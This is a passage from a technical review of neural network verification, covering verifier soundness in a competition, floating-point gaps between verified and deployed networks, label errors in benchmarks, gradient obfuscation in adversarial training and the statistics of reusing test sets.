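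The counts for each benchmark sometimes show whether a tool wrongly proved a false property or wrongly reported a violation of a true one. On the collision-avoidance benchmark, the leading tools proved 139 properties and refuted the other 47. ACT correctly refuted 46 of those 47 and received three penalties, so at least two of the penalties must have been for reporting violations of true properties. For NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP, the counts are compatible with either kind of error.

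The list also omits claimed proofs that nobody refuted. On the same vision transformer benchmark where Marabou had failed in 2023, ACT took first place by reporting proofs for all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. ACT's verdicts may all be correct, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples that an attack could find. But the designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, warn that because of this filtering the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

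The competition sometimes gave credit for proofs when there were none, as it did with SobolBox. This tool samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, so its estimated output range can be too narrow. Its developer describes its "unsat" verdicts, meaning that no counterexample exists, as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counted 204 of them as verified properties. Most are certainly true, because sound methods proved the same properties, but the scoring did not depend on those proofs.

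Five of the thirteen tools received no penalties, including Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its lack of penalties is encouraging, but for the hardest properties this means only that no competitor found a valid counterexample to one of its proofs.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, much as the hardness proof described at the beginning does. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the benchmark's designer knew in advance which ones. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such known answers to judge tools directly.

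### Why a tolerance changes the question

Even a counterexample can be disputed, because a verifier and the program that checks its answer may round differently. Earlier editions of the competition therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Under this rule, two contradictory verdicts can both count as correct.

The earlier network, with margin 0.7 − 8 · ReLU(x − 0.9), has a lowest margin of 0.06 on the interval [−0.98, 0.98], at x = 0.98. It is therefore robust on that interval, and a proof of robustness is correct. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the input, another tool may submit x = 0.99 as a counterexample, because the margin there is −0.02. This point shows that the network is not robust on the larger interval [−0.99, 0.99], but the property to be verified covers only [−0.98, 0.98]. A tolerance on the output has a similar effect, because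 a network with a lowest margin of 0.00005 is robust but fails if the rules require the margin to exceed 0.0001.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output misses this condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its 10 points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools' proofs.

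This is a reasonable compromise because it protects correct proofs without penalizing small rounding differences. However, ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output is not the exact value that most verifiers try to bound. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of a counterexample very close to the boundary can still depend on ONNX Runtime's numerical details.

### When the deployed network is not the verified one

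Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A *theoretically sound* verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier has to round. A *practically sound* verifier bounds every output the deployed network could produce on its hardware. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, and they know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of the deployed network's calculations can vary.

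The order of additions can vary because modern hardware performs many of them in parallel and combines the results as they become available. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and one neuron may add thousands. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the verifier follows an order known to give the lowest or highest value, but finding that order is hard in practice. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it gives a more accurate answer about the exact network rather than the deployed one.

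Earlier researchers had misled verifiers by exploiting numerical errors in optimisation software or differences in precision between verification and deployment. Szász and colleagues extended this to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. They built networks with behaviour that appears only under a particular order or precision of calculation. Such a network is safe when computed exactly, so a proof of its safety can be correct even though the deployed network may give entirely different answers. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of these networks.

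These networks were built to deceive, and the method requires detailed knowledge of where the network will run. The result matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. In an honestly trained network the differences are usually small. When a computer adds n numbers in the 32-bit format, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (the sum of the numbers' sizes),

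whatever the order. For a thousand numbers whose sizes add up to 100, this is about 0.006. For the four terms t, 1, −t and −0.5 it is about 6, much more than the proven margin of 0.5.

A developer can therefore ask for a proof that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. This requires tracking each layer's rounding errors through all later layers, and the resulting bound may be too large to be useful. Interval training should help a little, because it discourages large terms that cancel. Szász and colleagues mention another option, fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the same number of digits after the point. Its rounding errors have known limits, so practically sound verification is possible.

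Another way to close the gap is to verify the code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested whether this can be done with general software verifiers, which analyse programs in languages such as C and account for rounding. One of the smallest examples is the SoftSign activation, x / (|x| + 1), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit format it gives 0.9375 at x = 15, but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Rounding increases the denominator too much, so the output falls although the input has risen. A proof that a network's output always rises with an input could therefore fail in deployment.

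The benchmark by Manino and colleagues contains 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct verdicts are known in advance, in some cases because the team checked every possible input. On average, the eight verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. They often did not fully support mathematical functions such as tanh, and supplying the source code of these functions improved the results only slightly.

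Developers currently have to choose between verifiers that handle whole networks but assume exact arithmetic and software verifiers that account for rounding but seldom handle a whole network. However, Manino and colleagues found that most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared, so the present results may partly reflect how little attention neural network code had received.

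### Proving the verifier correct

No test can settle whether a verifier is sound, so some researchers apply formal proof to the verifier itself. In 2025 Tobler, Syeda and Murray published a robustness certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that lets programmers state what their code must do and checks mathematically that it does. The certifier applies a Lipschitz test like the one described earlier, which certifies a prediction if its margin exceeds √2 · K · ε.

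This test is only a few lines long, but it is easy to get wrong. Earlier programs often estimated the operator norm of a weight matrix by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes K too small. For example, suppose a network has a single layer whose matrix has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Its norm is 2, but the first estimate, from the vector (1, 0), is about 1.58. With an epsilon of 1, the test then requires a margin of 2.24 instead of 2.83. It certifies an input with a margin of 2.5, although an allowed change to the input can lower that margin to −0.33. A proof in Dafny rules out this error because the code must compute a true upper bound.

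This approach has so far produced a verified program for one comparatively simple test. Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN are much larger, run on graphics processors and often call commercial solvers, so proving one correct line by line would take far more work.

Another approach checks the mathematical rules inside a verifier automatically. ProveSound, a system Singh and colleagues presented in 2025, takes a description of a bounding method and tries to prove it sound for networks of any architecture. For example, the triangle relaxation bounds ReLU(t) from above by the line u(t − l)/(u − l) for an input t between l < 0 and u > 0. A solver looks for values of l, u and t that put this line below ReLU(t). None exist, so the rule is sound for every neuron in every network. If someone forgets to subtract l in the numerator and writes ut/(u − l), the solver can return the counterexample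 l = −1, u = 1 and t = 1, where the line gives 0.5 and ReLU gives 1.

Automatic proofs of this kind save researchers who invent new bounds from having to write each soundness proof by hand. But the proofs cover the rule, not necessarily the program that applies it. For example, a sound rule for average pooling would not have prevented the error in auto_LiRPA if the programmer had still moved the windows by the wrong distance.

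### Proofs that a small program can check

A third option is to have the verifier output a proof of each result, which a much simpler program then checks. The verifier itself then doesn't have to be proven correct. Counterexamples can already be checked independently by running the network on the submitted input, but a verifier normally provides no such evidence when it reports that no counterexample exists.

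The two-neuron network from the beginning, with margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.8) + 0.5 on [−1, 1], has a very short proof. The verifier records that it split the interval at x = −0.8 and gives a contradiction for each part.

- For x ≤ −0.8, the margin is x + 1.5. A counterexample would need x + 1.5 ≤ 0, and the interval requires −x ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 1.5 ≤ 1, which is false.
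- For x ≥ −0.8, the margin is 0.7. A counterexample would need 0.7 ≤ 0, which is also false.

The checker confirms that the parts cover the whole interval, that each ReLU has the stated form on each part, and that the inequalities add up as claimed. It does not search or choose where to split, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. In larger problems, the verifier also supplies the number by which to multiply each inequality before adding them. If a fault in the verifier produces an invalid proof, the checker will reject it, so only the checker has to be correct. The checker is small enough for people to inspect or verify formally.

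Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz described a verifier that produces checkable proofs in 2022, and the NeuralSAT developers have since published work on generating and checking them. Proofs can become very long because they need a contradiction for every subproblem that branch and bound creates. Zhou and colleagues also point out that proof production is tied to a specific verifier and can't be used to test most others. That limitation may not matter to a developer with one network to certify, since one proof-producing verifier would be enough if it could handle the network.

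Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require a proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. The 2026 rules did not require one. Requiring proofs would settle whether ACT had really proven all 200 properties of the vision transformers, though it would leave the rounding of the deployed network unchecked.

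## Whether the certified property is the one that matters

A developer can choose the wrong property to verify, even if every proof is correct. A robustness certificate depends on which label counts as correct and which region of inputs should keep that label, and no verifier checks these choices. Both often come from the same people and data as the training signal, so the same mistake can affect both the training and the proof.

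### A mistake that every check accepts

In a hypothetical traffic-sign dataset, 5% of the images show faded stop signs, and annotators are wrongly instructed to label these "no entry" in both the training and test data. A network that learns to reproduce these labels scores 100% on the test set, although it classifies only 95% of the signs correctly. If a verifier proves that every prediction is locally robust, the network's certified accuracy is also 100%. An equally robust network that classified every sign correctly would score only 95% on both measures.

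Random mistakes are less misleading because they contain no rule to learn and only lower the score of a correct network. A network can raise its score by repeating mistakes that follow a rule.

### Errors in widely used test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. They used a method called confident learning to decide which examples people should check:

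1. A model predicts the class probabilities of each example without having trained on that example.
2. The method compares predictions with labels to estimate how often examples of one class carry the label of another. This gives an estimated number of errors.
3. It flags that many examples, starting with those where the labelled class trails furthest behind a rival.
4. Five crowd workers look at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. The label counts as wrong if fewer than three of the five choose it.

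The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% on MNIST to 10.12% on QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. It was 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and 5.83% on ImageNet. Errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are too rare to change the main findings about certified training, although 0.54% is larger than some of the gaps between methods at an epsilon of 8/255.

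These rates are lower bounds, since workers saw only flagged examples. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which puts the total for ImageNet closer to 20%. More than half of the problems in the unflagged images arose because two labels were valid, so the share of plainly false labels is much smaller.

Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 ImageNet models on the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet-large, a big network, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed, but on these images the larger networks reproduced the annotators' mistakes more often. Northcutt and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the training labels or from years of selecting designs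 by their test scores.

Confident learning would miss the faded stop signs because it relies on disagreement between the model and the label, and the two agree on those signs. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a real dataset with this problem. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote some, and seven volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages.

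About 10.5% of the dataset's labels were wrong. Half of the mislabeled pages fitted none of the categories, and others fitted several. The remaining errors often went in one direction. For example, 84% of the 3,878 "letters" that received a new label were memos. The same kinds of errors occur in the training, validation and test data, so models learn them and predict the wrong labels with confidence.

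The best published accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, that model's output must match a faulty label on at least 9.3% of the pages. An extreme case is the pages whose only text is a notice that the image is not available online, most of which are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement.

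### When a language model writes the labels

Training and test labels are more likely to share mistakes when one language model produces both. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied a classifier that chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. One language model wrote 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages to fit given answers. It then answered each message without seeing the intended answer, and Khan and Misri discarded any message where the two answers differed. This screening removes occasional slips, but it cannot remove a mistake that the model makes both when writing a message and when answering it.

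A language model produced the test labels, and a language model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of them. The labels' true error rate could be higher or lower, because no person labelled anything and the two models may share mistakes.

Khan and Misri also deliberately corrupted 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Random errors lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%, and replacing each affected label with the one the classifier most easily confuses with it lowered accuracy to 79.4%. Each figure comes from one training run. The drop was visible only because the test labels did not contain the same errors.

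*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) shows how much the choice of test labels can matter. It trains classifiers to predict whether a language model's reasoning will reach the right answer. For one language model, GPT-4o mini labelled the training, validation and test data. For another, people labelled the test data and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of it, depending on the dataset. A classifier that imitated GPT-4o mini perfectly would therefore score 100% against GPT-4o mini's labels but only about 91% to 95% against the human labels.

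A second language model is a weak substitute for human annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), labels from a Llama model had an average F1 score of 0.44 against the majority vote of human annotators. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) Against GPT-4's labels the score was 0.62, so Llama's labels matched GPT-4's more closely than they matched people's. Showing human annotators a model's suggestions also inflated the measured performance, so a label is not necessarily independent of the model just because a person assigned it.

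Developers can still have good reason to train on model-written labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, using either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. They tested every classifier against human judgements. GPT-5.2's labels gave better classifiers for three of the four network types, at about a tenth of the cost.

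The human test labels also revealed a fault that labels from either language model would have hidden. Hakimi and colleagues tried four labelling set-ups with two language models, and all four labelled comments about border control as hostile 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. The topic was too small to affect the overall scores. Classifiers trained on model-written labels were also more confident when wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, 11% to 30% of errors had a stated probability above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels.

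### What sixty fresh labels can find

The fault in the traffic sign example is cheap to find. Draw 60 images at random and ask people to label them who have seen neither the old labels nor the faulty instructions. If 5% of the old labels are wrong and the new labellers make no mistakes, the chance that the sample contains no error is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%.

The sample has to be random. The network and the label never disagree, so a developer who rechecks only disagreements will find nothing. The new labellers must also not repeat the original mistake. If they repeat it half the time, the chance of missing the mistake rises to 22%, and if they follow the old instructions, they will miss it every time.

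Sixty labels can show that a problem exists, but they are too few to measure it well. Three errors in 60, the expected number, are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. If a rule affects only 1% of images, a sample of 60 will more likely than not include none of them.

Sampling each class separately is more efficient. In the example, if 20% of all images carry the label "no entry", a quarter of those labels are wrong. A random sample of 11 images from that class then has only a 4.2% chance of containing no errors. The tester does not know in advance which class is affected, so they have to sample them all. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) similarly advises researchers who use language models as annotators to check the errors in each class against trusted labels rather than rely on average accuracy.

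Such a check takes too little time to justify skipping it. The experts who reviewed ImageNet spent an average of 67 seconds per image, so one expert could label 60 images in just over an hour. Automated screening is less work but also less effective. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) tested two remedies, dropping labels the language model was unsure about and combining several of its answers. They recovered only 60% to 75% of the performance lost by not using trusted labels.

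Fresh labels can also be wrong. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, one listener checked 197 clips, and three of the listener's own labels were wrong. Newer machine labels are sometimes better than the old ones. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a language model to relabel an established training corpus, and three older systems improved by several points on test data that the relabelling had not touched. A good check therefore needs competent labellers, human or machine, whose mistakes have different causes from those of the original labellers.

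Reviewers can also miss patterns when they see only a small sample. An earlier review of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages estimated the error rate at 8.1%, while the full review found 9.0%, counted the same way. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many pages from a category.

### When the certified region contains another class

Local robustness extends each test image's label to every input in a region around it, which assumes that no allowed change alters the true class. This assumption can fail even if every test label is correct. Suppose that an input is a single number and the true class changes at 0.6. An epsilon of 0.5 is safe for an input at 0, but for an input at 0.2 it reaches 0.7. If a classifier labels 0.2 correctly and is proved to keep the same prediction throughout the region, it must be wrong between 0.6 and 0.7.

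Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens with handwritten digits. They altered MNIST images within a fixed epsilon so that people would read a different digit. They automated this by finding the closest image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and using it to guide the changes. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

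Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original. Everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered images, so ambiguity in the original digits does not explain the results below.

| Epsilon | Automatic changes that altered the digit | Handmade changes that altered the digit |
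|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an epsilon of 0.4 on the images made at that epsilon. The network gave the original test label for 96% of the 100 automatic examples. It agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was mathematically correct, but for many images it guaranteed a label that the human labellers rejected.

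An epsilon of 0.4 is extreme, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, an epsilon of 0.5 would let every image become the same uniform grey, and no classifier could be robust on two different digits. But 0.3 is a standard setting. The best network in CTBENCH certified 93.95% of MNIST at 0.3, so at most about 6% of its test images lack a certificate. If the 21% in the table holds for the whole test set, at least 15% of the images have a certificate that covers a different digit.

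The evidence is weaker for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 misled people on CIFAR-10 and changes of 32/255 could turn one class into another. No comparable conflict has been found at the usual sizes of 2/255 and 8/255.

### Smaller regions, or a different region for each input

Choosing a smaller epsilon prevents false guarantees if epsilon is below the smallest change that alters the true class of any input, but the certificates then cover only smaller changes. Because the same epsilon applies to every input, a single hard-to-read digit can require a tiny epsilon for all the others.

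Developers could instead set epsilon separately for each input. In the one-number example, the input at 0 could have a radius of almost 0.6 and the input at 0.2 a radius of almost 0.4. But choosing these radii requires knowing that the class changes at 0.6, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn. Tramèr and colleagues prove this more generally. If a distance measure placed every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything correctly, by picking the class of the nearest example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

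Although this rules out a perfect region, a developer could still choose a cautious one by picking a modest radius for each class and asking people to look at the most extreme images within it, much as Tramèr and colleagues did. Finding such images takes effort, though, and their automatic search at 0.4 succeeded far less often than a person using an image editor, so a failed search does not prove that the region is safe.

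Even with a smaller region, training a network to ignore small changes can also make it ignore some larger ones that matter. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained adversarially, even at an epsilon below 0.1, matched people's labels for the altered digits less often than an ordinary network did. Those digits lay outside the training region, so they would not have made a certificate for that region false. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

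### Rotation, brightness and camera motion

A box also excludes many harmless changes. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel doesn't change what it shows, but it can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white. That is a change of 255 steps, which is more than any box in common use allows.

A specification can describe such changes directly. For brightness, the allowed images are

x′ = x + t, with the same t between −0.2 and 0.2 added to every pixel.

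A box with an epsilon of 0.2 contains all these images, but it also lets each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels change independently, which can turn one digit into another. When all the pixels share a single t, the digit keeps its shape. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes an earlier tool, Semantify-NN, that builds rotation, translation or colour shift into the network as extra computation. Existing verification methods can then check a range of angles or shifts.

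Rotation is harder because each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes, and the verifier needs straight lines that enclose the curve. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit lines to sampled angles and then prove that the lines still bound the curve between the samples. For example, if a line is 0.1 above the curve at one angle and the gap can shrink by at most 0.05 per degree, the line stays on or above the curve for two degrees either way. Their method covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

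This work is moving towards aviation. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA used graphics processors to make such proofs faster and more precise. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the proofs to three-dimensional camera movements and applies them to a runway classifier, showing that the classifier is vulnerable to camera motion.

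These specifications match human judgement better than boxes do, but people still have to choose the limits. A 6 rotated by 5 degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Each proof also covers only the changes that someone has written as a formula, which is much harder to do for mud on a sign or rain on the lens than for a change of angle. A better region also doesn't correct a wrong label. If a faded stop sign is mislabelled "no entry" in the training data, a verifier could prove that the network classifies it as "no entry" from every permitted camera position.

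### Rules that do not come from the labels

A property taken from knowledge of the task can expose a labelling error, because checking it doesn't require labels. Suppose a classifier uses the thickness of a brake pad and a few other readings to decide between "safe" and "replace". Engineers know that if a pad gets thinner and nothing else changes, the answer must never go from "replace" to "safe". But a fault in the maintenance records has marked every pad thinner than 1 mm as "safe", in both the training data and the test data. A network that learns this error scores 100% on the test data. A verifier that checks the engineers' rule can return a counterexample, such as a pad that the network classifies as "replace" at 2 mm but "safe" at 0.5 mm, with the other readings unchanged.

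The competition network for aircraft components has to satisfy a rule of this kind, and the ACAS Xu tables go further and supply exact answers. Engineers can write such rules only when the inputs have a known meaning. Thickness is a single number, but no engineer can state how the pixels of a stop sign must relate to the answer. Rules can also be too weak to be useful by themselves, since a classifier that always answers "replace" never breaks the brake-pad rule.

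## Whether the check stays independent of the training

Developers usually train many networks, changing settings in response to the results of the check, or they build the check into the training loss. Either way, the process favours whatever classifier passes the check.

A sound proof remains valid under any amount of this. In interval training, the same bound serves as the training loss and as the proof, and the proof holds however training brought the bound down. Likewise, a developer can train 1,000 networks, run a verifier on all of them and keep the one with the most proofs. Each proof concerns fixed weights and a fixed region, so the 999 discarded networks do not affect it. (This assumes a verifier without faults, because picking the network with the most proofs can favour networks whose rounding errors mislead the verifier.)

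Attacks and statistical tests lack this protection. An attack may find no damaging input because the network has learned to defeat that particular attack. Once developers have used a test-set score, including certified accuracy, to choose among networks, it is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on new inputs.

### How a network can learn to defeat an attack

Training can reduce the loss that an attack finds either by making the network robust or by making the attack miss the worst input. The risk of a miss is greatest with a single-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the slope of the loss at the original input and moves every number in the input by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM therefore tests only one point, usually a corner of the allowed box.

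For example, take the margin

z3(x) = 2.5 − 2 · ReLU(x + 1) + 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x in [−1, 1], with an original input of 0. The margin is 0.5 at x = 0 and falls to the right, so FGSM jumps to x = 1. The margin there is 0.5 again, and the attack finds no error. But the margin is negative between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, and reaches −0.5 at x = 0.5. An attack that moves in steps of 0.25 reaches that point in two steps.

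Training on the FGSM loss may not fix this network. Increasing the weight of 4 lowers the loss by raising the margin at x = 1, but it does not change the margin at x = 0.5, where the second neuron is still off. The interval bound gives a lower limit on the margin of 2.5 − 4 + 0 = −1.5. Increasing the weight of 4 does not raise this limit, because the second neuron's output can be zero, but reducing the weight of 2 raises both the limit and the margin at x = 0.5.

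Misleading attack results were once common in published research. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that had no proofs but were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that following the slope of the loss did not lead attacks to the damaging inputs. The paper identified three types of obfuscation, developed attacks for each, and showed that such defences can be circumvented.

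Researchers have since improved their standard attacks. AutoAttack, for example, combines gradient attacks with random search, which needs no gradient. They also began to check defences for five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, and treated a defence that showed none of them as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, so passing this test is not conclusive either.

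### The collapse of single-step adversarial training

FGSM is attractive for adversarial training because it needs only one step per example. But *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) records such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255. Around the 13th pass over the training data, accuracy on the test images fell sharply under a ten-step PGD attack, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images. A developer who tested on new images but still used FGSM would have seen an improvement. The network had overfitted to FGSM, so only a different attack could reveal the problem.

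Starting FGSM from a random point helps but may only delay the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), ordinary FGSM training collapsed after about 30 passes and a randomised version after about 180. A developer who tested the randomised version for only 100 passes might have thought it safe.

Wong and colleagues partly rescued failing runs by measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping when it fell. Because this uses PGD to choose the final network, a developer should measure that network's robustness with a proof or with an attack used for neither training nor stopping.

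Adding a bound to the training loss is another remedy. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested this with three losses in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP combine the attack loss with the interval loss, as described earlier. The third, ForwAbs, adds a penalty to the attack loss. This penalty takes less compute than the interval loss because it needs one extra pass, which sends the width of the input box through the network with every weight made positive and every ReLU treated as switched on.

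De Palma and colleagues first trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. At 8/255, its accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped to almost zero about halfway through training, and at 24/255 it was zero by the third pass. Each of the three losses could prevent the collapse. They ran this experiment directly on the test images and showed only successful runs, so it shows that the losses can prevent the collapse, but not how reliably.

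For a fuller comparison, they trained a seven-layer network for 160 passes at 24/255 and chose the settings using separate validation images. The single-step attack was N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before the step. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM alone | 57.46% | 0.23% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 49.31% | 11.47% |
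| PGD, 10 steps | 39.99% | 15.14% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 30.15% | 14.39% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 23.03% | 14.79% |
| Intervals alone | 23.51% | 16.73% |

Interval training used no attack, so the network could not learn to defeat one. It had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 16.73%, and interval bounds proved robustness for 16.56% of the images. A stronger attack could therefore lower the accuracy by at most 0.17 points. After training with N-FGSM or PGD alone, interval bounds proved robustness for none of the images.

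Interval training had less than half the standard accuracy of N-FGSM. The benefit also depended on the task. At 8/255, N-FGSM did not collapse on this network and reached 37.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, while interval training reached 29.43%. On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM collapsed to 0.02% at 24/255. Exp-IBP raised this to 3.25%, but ten-step PGD reached 6.15%. On photographs of house numbers, adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse that N-FGSM alone had avoided.

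On harder data, stopping early may work as well as adding a bound to the loss. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 at 24/255, De Palma and colleagues took the N-FGSM network from the point in training where it did best under a 50-step PGD attack. Its AutoAttack accuracy on validation images was 4.34%, slightly higher than that of the final networks trained with ForwAbs (4.14%) or Exp-IBP (3.74%). The differences are well within the variation between runs. Adding a bound to the loss therefore does not always prevent the collapse, though verifying the network at the end of training would reveal the false robustness in every case.

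### Choosing networks by their test scores

A network's certified accuracy on a test set only estimates its true rate on new inputs. If the developer fixed the network before drawing n test images, the chance that its score differs from the true rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For k networks, the chance that at least one score is off by more than t is at most k times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for t gives

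t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), t is 1.4 percentage points for one network, 2.2 for 300, and only 3.0 for a million. With 500 images, it is 6.1 points for one network and 9.7 for 300.

The formula holds only if the developer fixes all k networks before seeing any test result. Automated searches often choose each new setting based on earlier scores, and researchers build on whichever published method scored best on CIFAR-10. Such choices are called *adaptive* and can produce much larger errors. They may partly explain why certified accuracy fell in the June 2026 rerun that chose settings using separate validation images.

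Suppose that 10,000 test images fall into two equally common classes and that 300 classifiers all guess at random. Their scores will probably all lie within 2.2 percentage points of 50%. The developer asks only whether each classifier scored above 50%, reverses the answers of those that did not, and takes a majority vote of all 300. Each classifier then agrees with about 50.4% of the test labels, and voting combines these small advantages. The combined classifier scores about 55.5% on the test set but is still right only half the time on new images. With 10,000 guessers, it would score about 79% on the test set.

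The combined classifier is only one more network, but the developer did not fix it in advance. It depends on 300 yes-or-no answers, which could have come out in 2^300 ways. Setting k = 2^300 in the formula gives a margin of 10.3 points, which does cover the error. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of argument, which counts the outcomes the developer could have seen.

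### Rules for reusing a test set

Hiding the test images from developers, as AMLAS requires, only partly solves the problem, because the scores still reveal something about the images, as in the example, where the developer never saw an image or a label. The safest remedy is to use a new test set for each final decision. If this is too expensive, the people who hold the test data can limit how much their answers reveal.

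Dwork and colleagues propose SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions and relies on most answers being unsurprising. Suppose a developer asks 300 times whether a network's certified accuracy is at least as high as expected, and the data holder stops answering after the fifth "no". Only about 20 billion sequences of answers are then possible, instead of 2^300. This reduces the margin that the formula gives for the developer's final choice of network from 10.3 points to 3.7.

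Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a network's average result on the training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they agree, and otherwise receives an estimate of the true value with random noise added. The noise provides *differential privacy*, meaning that replacing any one data point hardly changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues prove that conclusions drawn from such answers carry over to new data. To use the method for certified accuracy, a developer would have to run the verifier on training images too.

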